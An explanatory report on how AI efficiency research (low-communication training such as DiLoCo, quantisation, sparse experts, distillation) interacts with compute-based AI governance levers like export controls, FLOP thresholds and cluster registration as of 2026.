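# Should Safety-Minded Researchers Publish Efficiency Work That Weakens AI Governance?

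## What is efficiency research, and which controls on AI rely on scarce computing power?

Efficiency research is work that reduces the computation, memory or communication needed to train or run an AI model of a given ability. Most of it is ordinary engineering, done so that experiments finish sooner, companies spend less on electricity, and universities can study models they cannot now afford. Several of the methods governments use to oversee advanced AI are effective only because the strongest models need very large numbers of specialised chips, mostly gathered in a few big buildings. Officials can find the buildings, count the chips and decide who may buy them. As a side effect, research that lets developers use fewer chips, or spread them over many places, makes this oversight harder.

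Some researchers who find such methods want the oversight to work. Suppose one of them has a technique that halves the cost of training, or that lets distant groups of chips train one model together over slow connections. Publishing it would help developers with small budgets and let other scientists check it and build on it. It would also give the technique to every developer whom governments might wish to restrain, and nobody can take a published paper back. Whether publishing is wise depends partly on which existing controls the technique affects. Controls differ a good deal in how much such techniques affect them, and several changed during 2026.

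### What training and running a model take

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. For a language model, the computer runs text through the network, measures how badly the network predicted each next piece of a word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It does this over trillions of word-pieces. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, during which the weights stay fixed.

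Both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions. These are counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Third Way, a US think tank, compares the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per weight per word-piece, so a model with 100 billion weights (10^11) that trains on 10 trillion word-pieces (10^13) takes roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This total is different from the speed of a chip, or of a building full of chips, which is measured in operations per second.

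No single chip could finish such a job in a useful time, so developers split it across a cluster, a large group of chips that works as one machine. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes clusters of tens of thousands of chips that draw as much power as tens of thousands of US households. A year later, the largest training runs needed well over 100 megawatts, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025).

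The chips in a cluster have to share results as they work. In one standard arrangement, several copies of the model train in parallel, each on its own share of the data, and must merge their changes before continuing. These merges are frequent and move a lot of data, so a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. The links between chips therefore matter almost as much as the chips, and developers have had a strong technical reason to put all the chips in one building.

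Inference can take far fewer chips than training. Running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen, by the estimate of Sastry and colleagues, although serving a popular product takes thousands. Inference still accounts for most AI computing because so many people use the models at once. Amazon's cloud business put the share at 90% of its own workload. A government that watches for large clusters may well miss somebody running a single copy, even if it sees a company serving millions of customers.

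Different kinds of efficiency research aim to reduce different computing needs. Low-communication training lets groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, so fast links matter less. Compression makes a finished model smaller and cheaper to run, for instance by quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Better training algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, so a developer can train a more capable model with the same number of FLOP.

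### Why governments reach for the chips

Sastry and eighteen co-authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities name four properties that make computing power a good thing to govern. Their account has become the standard one.

Computing power is detectable because a data centre for frontier AI can cover several football fields, needs permits and a large power supply, and generally shows up in satellite images. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. But an outside observer cannot tell whether the machines are training an AI model or doing something else, so a regulator needs reports from the operator to find out.

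Computing power is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and while one customer is using it, another cannot. It is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speeds. Its supply chain is also concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre chips. A handful of governments can regulate all of these firms.

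The paper then rates the other ingredients of AI on the same four properties. Computing power rates high on every one. Algorithms rate low on detectability and only medium on the rest, because anyone can easily copy a published idea. This comparison explains much of the unease about efficiency research. An efficiency paper describes an algorithm that lets readers replace some computing power, which governments can control, with algorithms, which they mostly cannot.

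Controls on computing power matter only as long as AI ability depends on large amounts of computation. As evidence that it does, Sastry and colleagues cite scaling laws, which are measured regularities: a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its size, data and training computation grow. The laws are less reliable as a guide to how well a model will do a particular task. Sastry and colleagues also cite the AI pioneer Rich Sutton, who observed that simple methods given more computation have tended to overtake methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge. Developers' spending fits this pattern. The computation behind notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, while the computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, and bigger budgets made up the difference. Companies would hardly have spent so much if they had known a cheaper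 way to get the same result. Sastry and colleagues do not treat the situation as permanent, however. They list algorithmic progress among the limits of their approach, and they warn that training spread over many data centres might undermine detection if it became practical.

### The levers and their status at the end of 2026

A governance lever is a point at which a government or other authority can observe, limit or stop AI development. The **chip export control** is the oldest chip-based lever still in use. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI, and it updated the restrictions a year later. Policy has wavered since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In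 January 2026 new licensing terms reopened a path for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China just as Congress was taking more interest in restricting rented access to chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this combination as sending mixed signals.

Rented access had become the obvious gap in export controls, because customers can use chips over the internet without owning them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which US law allowed. When Tan wrote in May, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to treat remote access as an export, but it had not become law.

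The Commerce Department then used its own powers to issue a rule on remote access. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced the rule on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and it took effect four days later. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also extends chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for model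 weights. Public comment runs until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

One clause in it bears directly on efficiency research. The test of what is "significant" applies either to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share resources, taken together. The drafters no longer assume that a large amount of computing power sits in one place.

The second main control is the **compute threshold**, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a federal threshold in the United States. It required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that no publicly known model had reached the higher threshold. President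 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The European Commission can also designate models below it based on their capabilities, and it can update the threshold, though the Act gives no formula for doing so. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models itself, restricting their access to the market, and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

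California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The count covers both whole-number and decimal operations, and it includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The law mostly requires openness. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and the state gains ways to check them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, traces this approach to the state's earlier expert review. The strictest rules apply only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more.

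New York has a similar law, and Illinois enacted one in mid-2026. New York's version at first also covered distilled models, small models that learn from the outputs of a larger one. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced this provision with California's language. That is a loss for anyone worried about compression, because the provision would have covered some models whose own training was cheap.

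California's legislators recognized in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that their threshold may not always be enough, because models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose "significant catastrophic risk" and call for further legislation. Congress may override state AI laws before efficiency gains make them ineffective. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

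Thresholds also have a weakness unrelated to new algorithms. Ansari points out that the EU and US rules relied on figures companies reported themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

**Cluster registration** would give regulators a record of large computing clusters to check other information against. The 2023 order required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, if it had fast internal links and was in a single data centre. Running at that speed without interruption, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. The requirement ended when the order was revoked. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, which remains a proposal.

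**Customer checks by cloud providers** are modelled on banking, where banks must by law know who their clients are. The 2023 order included such checks for foreign customers. Ansari thinks they are straightforward for any one provider but difficult across many, because no provider sees what a customer does elsewhere. The November 2026 rule gives data-centre operators a strong reason to find out where their larger customers are headquartered, though it does not impose a general duty to check.

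In June 2026 the US government also imposed a different kind of control, **export restrictions on finished models**, on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that after a two-week halt, Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to particular federal agencies and companies. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its own new model, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026). *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by 1 July the government was lifting the controls on both Anthropic models.

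The episode was short, but it showed that a government can act on a model directly, without controlling chips. This worked because Anthropic controlled access to its models. Kitson cites critics who objected that customers could turn to Chinese open-weight models, which a company can download and run itself. That alternative becomes more practical as inference gets cheaper.

### Which research touches which lever

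Which parts of compute governance efficiency research weakens depends on the technique. Kryś and colleagues say that low-communication training changes where the chips can be but does little to reduce how many a developer needs, so they expect export controls to stay relevant. They worry that it will weaken detection, the ability to shut down a training run, and thresholds, which depend on somebody seeing the whole run. Compression has almost the opposite pattern, because somebody must still train the large model first, in plain view, but afterwards more people can run it on hardware that no regulator tracks.

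Better training algorithms most directly weaken rules that set a fixed FLOP threshold, because developers can then train equally capable models below it. They also weaken export controls somewhat, because developers can achieve more with each chip that gets through. The table is a rough guide, and a single paper can belong in more than one row.

| Kind of efficiency research | Levers it touches most | Levers it touches least |
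|---|---|---|
| Low-communication training | Detection of large sites; cluster registration; shutting down a training run; customer checks; compute thresholds | Chip export controls, because the total need for chips stays much the same |
| Compression and cheaper inference | Customer checks on those who run models; restrictions on released models, where open alternatives exist; export controls on chips for inference | Detection and registration of the clusters that train the original large model |
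| Better training algorithms | Compute thresholds and reporting rules with a fixed number of FLOP; chip export controls, in part | Detection of the very largest sites, for as long as leading developers keep building them |

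## How does low-communication training work, and which controls does it weaken?

In ordinary data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model. After every batch of text, each group computes a gradient, a list with one number for every weight that gives the direction and amount the weight should change to reduce the error. The groups average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy, so the copies stay identical. Each round is called a step, and a large run can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

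A gradient contains one number for each of the model's weights. For a model with 10 billion weights, at 16 bits (two bytes) per number, that is 20 gigabytes, or 160 billion bits. A connection of 100 megabits per second would take 1,600 seconds, about 27 minutes, to send the gradient once, and would have to send one at every step. In INTELLECT-1, a real training run with a model of this size, the computation took about 23 seconds a step, so chips on such a connection would be idle nearly all the time. The research group Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years to train this way at typical home upload speeds.

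### An exchange every 500 steps

Low-communication methods let the copies diverge for a while before merging them. The best known is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind adapted it from federated learning, in which many devices train one model together while each keeps its own data. Let θ be the weights of the shared model, k the number of groups and H the number of steps between exchanges. One round goes as follows.

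1. Each group copies the shared weights θ and trains alone for H steps on its own data, using AdamW, a standard algorithm for adjusting a language model's weights. Group i ends with slightly different weights, θᵢ.
2. Each group works out how far it has moved: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This list of differences is the pseudo-gradient.
3. The groups exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
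4. A second algorithm, the outer optimiser, uses Δ to update the shared weights, and every group starts again from the result.

The simplest outer optimiser would be θ ← θ − Δ, which just sets the shared weights to the average of the groups' weights. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running memory, v, of earlier movement:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here μ sets how much of the earlier movement carries over and η sets the size of the update. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two groups finish with it at 0.90 and 0.94. The differences, 0.10 and 0.06, average 0.08, so plain averaging would move the weight to 0.92. If earlier rounds had also lowered the weight, momentum would add to the decrease. Douillard and colleagues tried several outer optimisers, and plain averaging did noticeably worse than this momentum-based one.

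The pseudo-gradient still has one number per weight, so each exchange for the 10-billion-weight model still moves 20 gigabytes and takes 27 minutes. But exchanges now happen only once every 500 steps, so they add an average of about 3 seconds per step.

DiLoCo slightly outperformed ordinary training in a test by Douillard and colleagues, even though its groups spend hundreds of steps pulling the model in different directions. The test used eight groups and a model of 150 million weights, which had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training. It measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary training with the same data and computation, and an exchange at every step, reached 15.30. Lengthening the gap between DiLoCo's exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

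"500 times less communication" is best read as a result about small models, though, because the largest in the paper had 400 million weights. Two larger runs described below, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, communicated more often (every 100 and every 30 steps, respectively) and also relied on compressing what they sent.

### Smaller messages and less waiting

The 3 seconds a step is also only an average. After 500 steps without communication, the connection has to carry 20 gigabytes at once while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo, which came out in January 2025, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them in turn, so the connection never has to carry the whole model at once, though the total amount of data stays the same. The groups also keep training while a fragment is in transit, and incorporate the result a few steps later. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*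 (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that short delays of this kind hardly affect the quality of the model.

Gradient compression shrinks the messages the groups send. Quantisation does this by using fewer bits for each number, much as it does for a finished model. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the 27-minute exchange to under 7 minutes. In a test on a model with 2 billion weights, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that this raised the prediction error by only 0.09%. The error rose by 32% at 2 bits and by 83% at 1 bit.

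Developers can also leave most of the numbers out. This is sparsification, and Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a version of it that sends only the largest changes and saves the remainder for later. Each group keeps a buffer, eᵢ, of what it has not yet sent:

Sᵢ = Q(Top-k(βeᵢ + Δᵢ))

eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ − Sᵢ

Top-k selects the largest entries (here k is the number of entries kept, not the number of groups), Q rounds them to a few bits, and Sᵢ is the resulting message. The factor β, set at 0.95, makes old leftovers fade slowly. From each block of 4,096 numbers, each group sent only 64. Each number took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so a block needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send everything at 32 bits. For a model with 72 billion weights, this shrinks one group's message from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Two-bit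 values worked here although they failed in Google's test, probably because the buffer saves what rounding loses and sends it later.

Even with small messages, every group in DiLoCo has to wait for the slowest, and one broken group can hold up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, removes this wait by letting each group (a "learner") train at its own pace. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, waits briefly for stragglers, and merges what it has, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text. It then sends the result back. A learner that breaks down drops out and rejoins when it recovers.

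The engineers wanted decoupled training because chips fail. If each chip fails once a year, a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a system, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that eight decoupled learners spent 88% of their time on useful work. Ordinary training spent 58% if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. The company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives only 27% for ordinary training. That matches the paper's figure for a system that cannot continue with fewer chips, so 58% is the fairer comparison.

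### Does the model come out worse?

The most systematic evidence comes from a scaling study at Google. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with one, two, four or eight groups that exchanged updates every 30 steps. They tuned the settings separately for each combination and for ordinary training, so neither method had an unfair advantage. The table gives the change in prediction error relative to ordinary training.

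| Model size | Two groups | Four groups | Eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million weights | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million weights | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion weights | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of groups and shrinks as the model grows. Charles and colleagues fitted curves to these results and used them to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights. DiLoCo beat ordinary training at both sizes, as the curves had predicted for two groups, with less than a hundredth of the communication. The pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, as Charles and colleagues point out, and there is little theory to support the method, so the case for it rests on experiments.

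Offsetting a 1% rise in prediction error takes a lot of computation. Epoch AI estimates from the same data that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training computation. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 groups implies using six times as many FLOP for the same result. Nobody has tested that, and larger models might lose less efficiency. Still, low-communication training is almost as efficient as ordinary training for a company with a few very large sites, but it may be much less efficient for a network of thousands of small contributors.

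Google DeepMind has since tested training across a few large sites in practice. Douillard reports that the team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The sites communicated at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can roughly supply. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional exchanges over the same distances. Models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

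Douillard does not tie those averages to the 12-billion-weight run. They are close to the paper's results for a model with 5 billion weights, and the largest model the paper uses to compare the two methods has 9 billion. So there is good evidence that quality holds up in models with a few billion weights. Extending that to frontier models, which are far larger, is an extrapolation, but a fairly encouraging one, because the gap narrows with size in both Google studies.

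### Training over the public internet

Google owns all of its sites. Several start-ups have tried the harder task of training across chips that belong to different people and communicate over ordinary internet connections.

INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024, had 10 billion weights and up to 14 participants at a time. The participants exchanged 8-bit pseudo-gradients every 100 steps. Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 38 minutes of computing and then about 8 minutes of exchange, so the chips were busy 82% of the time. The model was weak, scoring 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. But it was not obviously weak for the computation it used, since Epoch AI puts it level with a small conventional model trained with a similar amount at around the same time.

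Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues trained with the sparsification described above, was much larger and did much better. In each round, the chips computed for 20 minutes and exchanged data for 70 seconds, so they were busy about 94% of the time. Anyone with suitable data-centre chips could join without permission. An automatic validator scored each submission by whether it improved the model's predictions and accepted at most 20 per round. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with about 17 in an average round.

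The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on MMLU. K2, a model of similar size trained on a conventional cluster, scored 65.5%, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of seven benchmarks and did worse on the other four. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training method, because the models were trained on different data and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. But they do show that the run produced a usable large model, which earlier attempts had not. Psyche Consilience, a run with 40 billion weights and invited participants, scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

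DiLoCo requires every group to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers once the model is large. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a newer system that splits the model so that each machine holds only some of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights. Each unit of computing power produced 63% as much training as it would in a conventional cluster, and the model was nearly as good as a conventionally trained one. The run was much smaller than Covenant-72B, which remains the largest publicly reported run of this kind.

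The next table estimates the computation in each run with the rule of six FLOP per weight per word-piece.

| Run | Weights | Word-pieces | Training computation | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Invited participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Invited participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Anyone |
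| Pluralis-8B (the *Agora* run) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | Anyone |

Even the largest of these is about 20 times below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 200 times below California's 10^26. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The gap does not appear to have closed since then, because Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI had already allowed for and frontier runs have kept growing.

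The trend is less comforting for regulators, because internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in roughly five and a half years. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, but it doubts that these rates will continue because it does not expect volunteers and small companies to gather enough chips this decade.

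To gauge how much computing power decentralized projects might gather, Epoch AI looked at Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak speed, Folding@home could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one. Kryś and colleagues warn that the comparison is loose because training a model is very different from simulating proteins.

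### One owner or many

The effect on governance depends on who owns the chips. Kryś and colleagues ask policymakers to distinguish between distributed and decentralised training. In distributed training, one organisation runs a job across several distant sites, as Google did. In decentralised training, many parties contribute computers and nobody is in charge. Journalists and researchers often call both "decentralised", and some of the alarm about low-communication training comes from applying worries about volunteer networks to companies that any government can contact.

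In practice, the line is less sharp than in the definitions. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralised. Anyone could join the Covenant-72B training run, but its organisers chose the data and the design. They also changed the training settings partway through, once because too few participants had joined and again when progress stalled. Participants exchanged their updates through one company's cloud storage. A government that wanted to stop the run could therefore have approached the organisers or the storage company.

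Kryś and colleagues describe four ways in which these methods could weaken oversight.

Distributed training **lowers detectability** by removing the need for one enormous site, though the effect is small so far. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run that draws 10 gigawatts across about a dozen sites. Each site would still use more than 800 megawatts, several times what the largest whole training runs needed in 2025, so it would be very hard to hide from satellites and power companies. Epoch AI also expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread a run across sites in this way.

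Lennart Heim, who co-wrote Sastry's paper, and Konstantin Pilz, who also studies compute governance, think the fears are overstated. They told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even across many locations. A government can watch that many companies by tracking their chip purchases. Transformer adds that linking many small sites would require laying huge amounts of optical fibre, which is also easy to spot. Google's four-region run needed no new cables. This weakens the argument about fibre, though the model was small, and leaves the argument about ownership unaffected.

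Training runs are much harder to detect when the chips belong to many people. The largest single data centres hold less than 2% of the world's AI chips, by Epoch AI's count, and a run that can use the rest doesn't need a large building that would reveal it. Registers of single large clusters, like the one required by the 2023 US executive order, could also miss such a run.

**Weaker shutdown** is the effect that follows most directly from the engineering. A system that keeps training when a learner breaks down will also keep training when someone switches that learner off. With eight learners, closing one site slows the run by about an eighth. This matters little if Google owns all eight, because a court order to Google covers them and the syncer. In a true peer-to-peer network, where the computers coordinate among themselves and replace any that drop out, Kryś and colleagues see no obvious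 point at which to intervene and nobody to hold accountable. They contrast this with open-weight models, which anyone can download but which still need data centres that a government can reach to serve large numbers of users.

**Runs divided among providers** are a problem for compute thresholds and customer checks. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for splitting one training run into smaller jobs at several cloud companies so that no company sees enough to raise questions. Low-communication methods make this more practical because the jobs need to exchange little data. To catch it, cloud companies would have to share information about their customers, and in 2025 Kryś and colleagues judged that work on such checks was moving too slowly. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try compute structuring.

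Low-communication training does not change the legal duty. The European and Californian thresholds count the computation in the whole run, wherever it takes place, and low-communication training if anything increases that count, since more groups need more FLOP for the same result. But it makes compliance harder to check. The rules already depend on developers reporting their own figures, and dividing a run removes one of the few ways an outsider might notice a false one.

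**Wider spread of capability** means more people can train and own strong models. Kryś and colleagues think this would matter most if the companies that now release open-weight models stopped doing so, because volunteer networks could then become the main source of new ones. For now, these networks produce models comparable to conventional ones from 2023 or 2024, so they give a government worried about frontier abilities little reason for concern.

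Reinforcement learning could change this faster than larger pretraining runs. In this later stage, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Most of the computation goes into making the attempts, which separate machines can do with very little communication, using a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 contributed machines this way to train a model with 32 billion weights, starting from an existing open-weight one. Later tests suggested that the model did slightly worse than the one it started from, and Kryś and colleagues could not tell whether the decentralised set-up was the cause. Still, reinforcement learning suits scattered computers far better than pretraining does. Transformer makes an exception for it for this reason, and Heim and Pilz's reassurance is about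 pretraining.

Low-communication training barely weakens export controls, because developers still need as many chips as before. The companies with the most chips can also adopt any of these methods, as Kryś and colleagues point out, and Google has already done so. Epoch AI estimates that the largest active volunteer network at the end of 2025 ran about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. Better communication would not have made up for the missing chips.

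The methods make old chips more useful. In Google's tests, models trained on a mixture of chip generations did as well as models trained on one kind, according to Douillard. A country that cannot buy new chips could therefore get more use out of the chips it already has. That weakens the controls a little, but old chips wear out, and they do less work for the same electricity.

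## How do compression and better algorithms lower what a compute limit catches?

Compression and better algorithms reduce the computing a developer needs to train models, run them, or both, whereas low-communication training hardly changes it. As a result, a capability that once took a reportable training run can later come from a run below the reporting limit.

### Fewer bits for each weight

Quantisation saves memory in direct proportion to the bits it removes:

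memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion weights therefore takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The difficulty is that four bits can represent only 16 different values. A common solution is to divide the weights into small blocks and store each weight, w, as a whole number of steps, q, with a step size, s, that suits the block:

s = largest absolute weight in the block ÷ 7

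q = round(w ÷ s)

Every q lies between −7 and 7, so it fits in four bits, and the model uses s × q in place of w when it runs. Suppose a block contains the weights 0.70, 0.42 and −0.13. The step size is 0.10, the stored numbers are 7, 4 and −1, and the model calculates with 0.70, 0.40 and −0.10. One unusually large weight would increase the step size and round the small weights in its block to zero, so engineers keep the blocks small. The step sizes also take up memory, so the total is slightly above 35 gigabytes.

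Quantising a finished model changes who can run it but not who can train it.

Developers can also use shorter numbers during training. The Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the heavy calculation for its V3 model in 8 bits instead of 16, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In trials on two smaller models, this changed the prediction error by less than 0.25%. In theory, 8-bit calculation is twice as fast, so a training run needs less time on the chips, which weakens export controls a little. The number of calculations stays the same, so the run still counts just as much toward a legal FLOP limit.

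### Using part of the model at a time

An ordinary, or dense, model uses every weight to process each word-piece. A sparse expert model (also called a mixture of experts) divides much of the network into blocks called experts. For each word-piece, a small component called the router scores the experts, picks the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 of 256 experts this way and adds one more that processes every word-piece. In total, it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each word-piece.

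In a sparse model, the rule of six FLOP per weight per word-piece applies only to the active weights. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek-V3's training cost at 250 billion FLOP per word-piece, compared with 2,448 billion for a dense Meta model with 405 billion weights. A smaller dense model might do as well as Meta's, so the comparison doesn't show that sparse models are ten times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a gain of about 2×, taken from earlier studies.

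Sparse experts reduce the compute needed for both training and running a model. They don't save memory, because any expert could be needed for the next token, so all 671 billion weights have to be loaded. They are therefore more useful to a company with a data centre than to someone with one machine.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". Ordinary text only tells a model which word-piece came next. A teacher can supply a probability for every possible next word-piece, which is far more information. The student then adjusts its own probabilities, p, to bring them closer to the teacher's, t. One standard measure of the difference is

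D = Σ p × log(p ÷ t)

where the sum runs over all possible word-pieces and D is zero if the two agree exactly. DeepSeek used this measure to merge several specialist models into one when it made V4, the successor to V3. Companies that want to learn from a competitor's model usually can't see its probabilities, so they train on its written answers.

Distillation can save a lot of computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train the teacher. Distillation changes who can train a model and who can run one, but only after somebody has trained a stronger model.

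### Cheaper answers

While a model writes, it stores a set of numbers for each earlier word-piece so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache takes 70 kilobytes per word-piece, compared with 516 for the dense Meta model. For a text of 100,000 word-pieces, that is about 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

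The model also has to use those earlier word-pieces, in a step called attention, and the work increases steeply as the text gets longer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small added component that selects the most relevant earlier word-pieces so the model can skip the rest. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that, when the text is one million word-pieces long, the larger version of V4 needs 27% of the FLOP per word-piece and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needed. Another method is to predict an extra word-piece ahead and check it afterwards. V3's predictions are right 80% to 90% of the time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

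*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make running models about 3× more efficient each year across the industry, after excluding the effects of falling chip prices and competition between sellers. These gains mostly affect who can run a model, but they also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning, since most of that compute goes to inference.

| Technique | Effect on who can train | Effect on who can run |
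|---|---|---|
| Quantising a finished model | None | Large, because the model needs less memory |
| 8-bit training | Some, through shorter use of the chips | Some, if the developer also releases 8-bit weights |
| Sparse experts | Large, through fewer FLOP | Answers cost less, but memory needs stay high |
| Distillation | Large, for those who can get a stronger model's outputs | Large, because the student is smaller |
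| Smaller caches and sparse attention | Small, except in reinforcement learning | Large, especially for long texts |

### Effective compute

To compare training runs that used different methods, researchers multiply the physical computation, C, by algorithmic efficiency, A. The product is called effective compute:

effective compute = A × C

If algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles, a developer can reach the same ability with half the FLOP. If A grows by a factor g each year, an ability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take C₀ ÷ gᵗ after t years. For example, if efficiency triples each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, barely above the European threshold. After four years it will take 1.2 × 10^24, about an eighth of the threshold.

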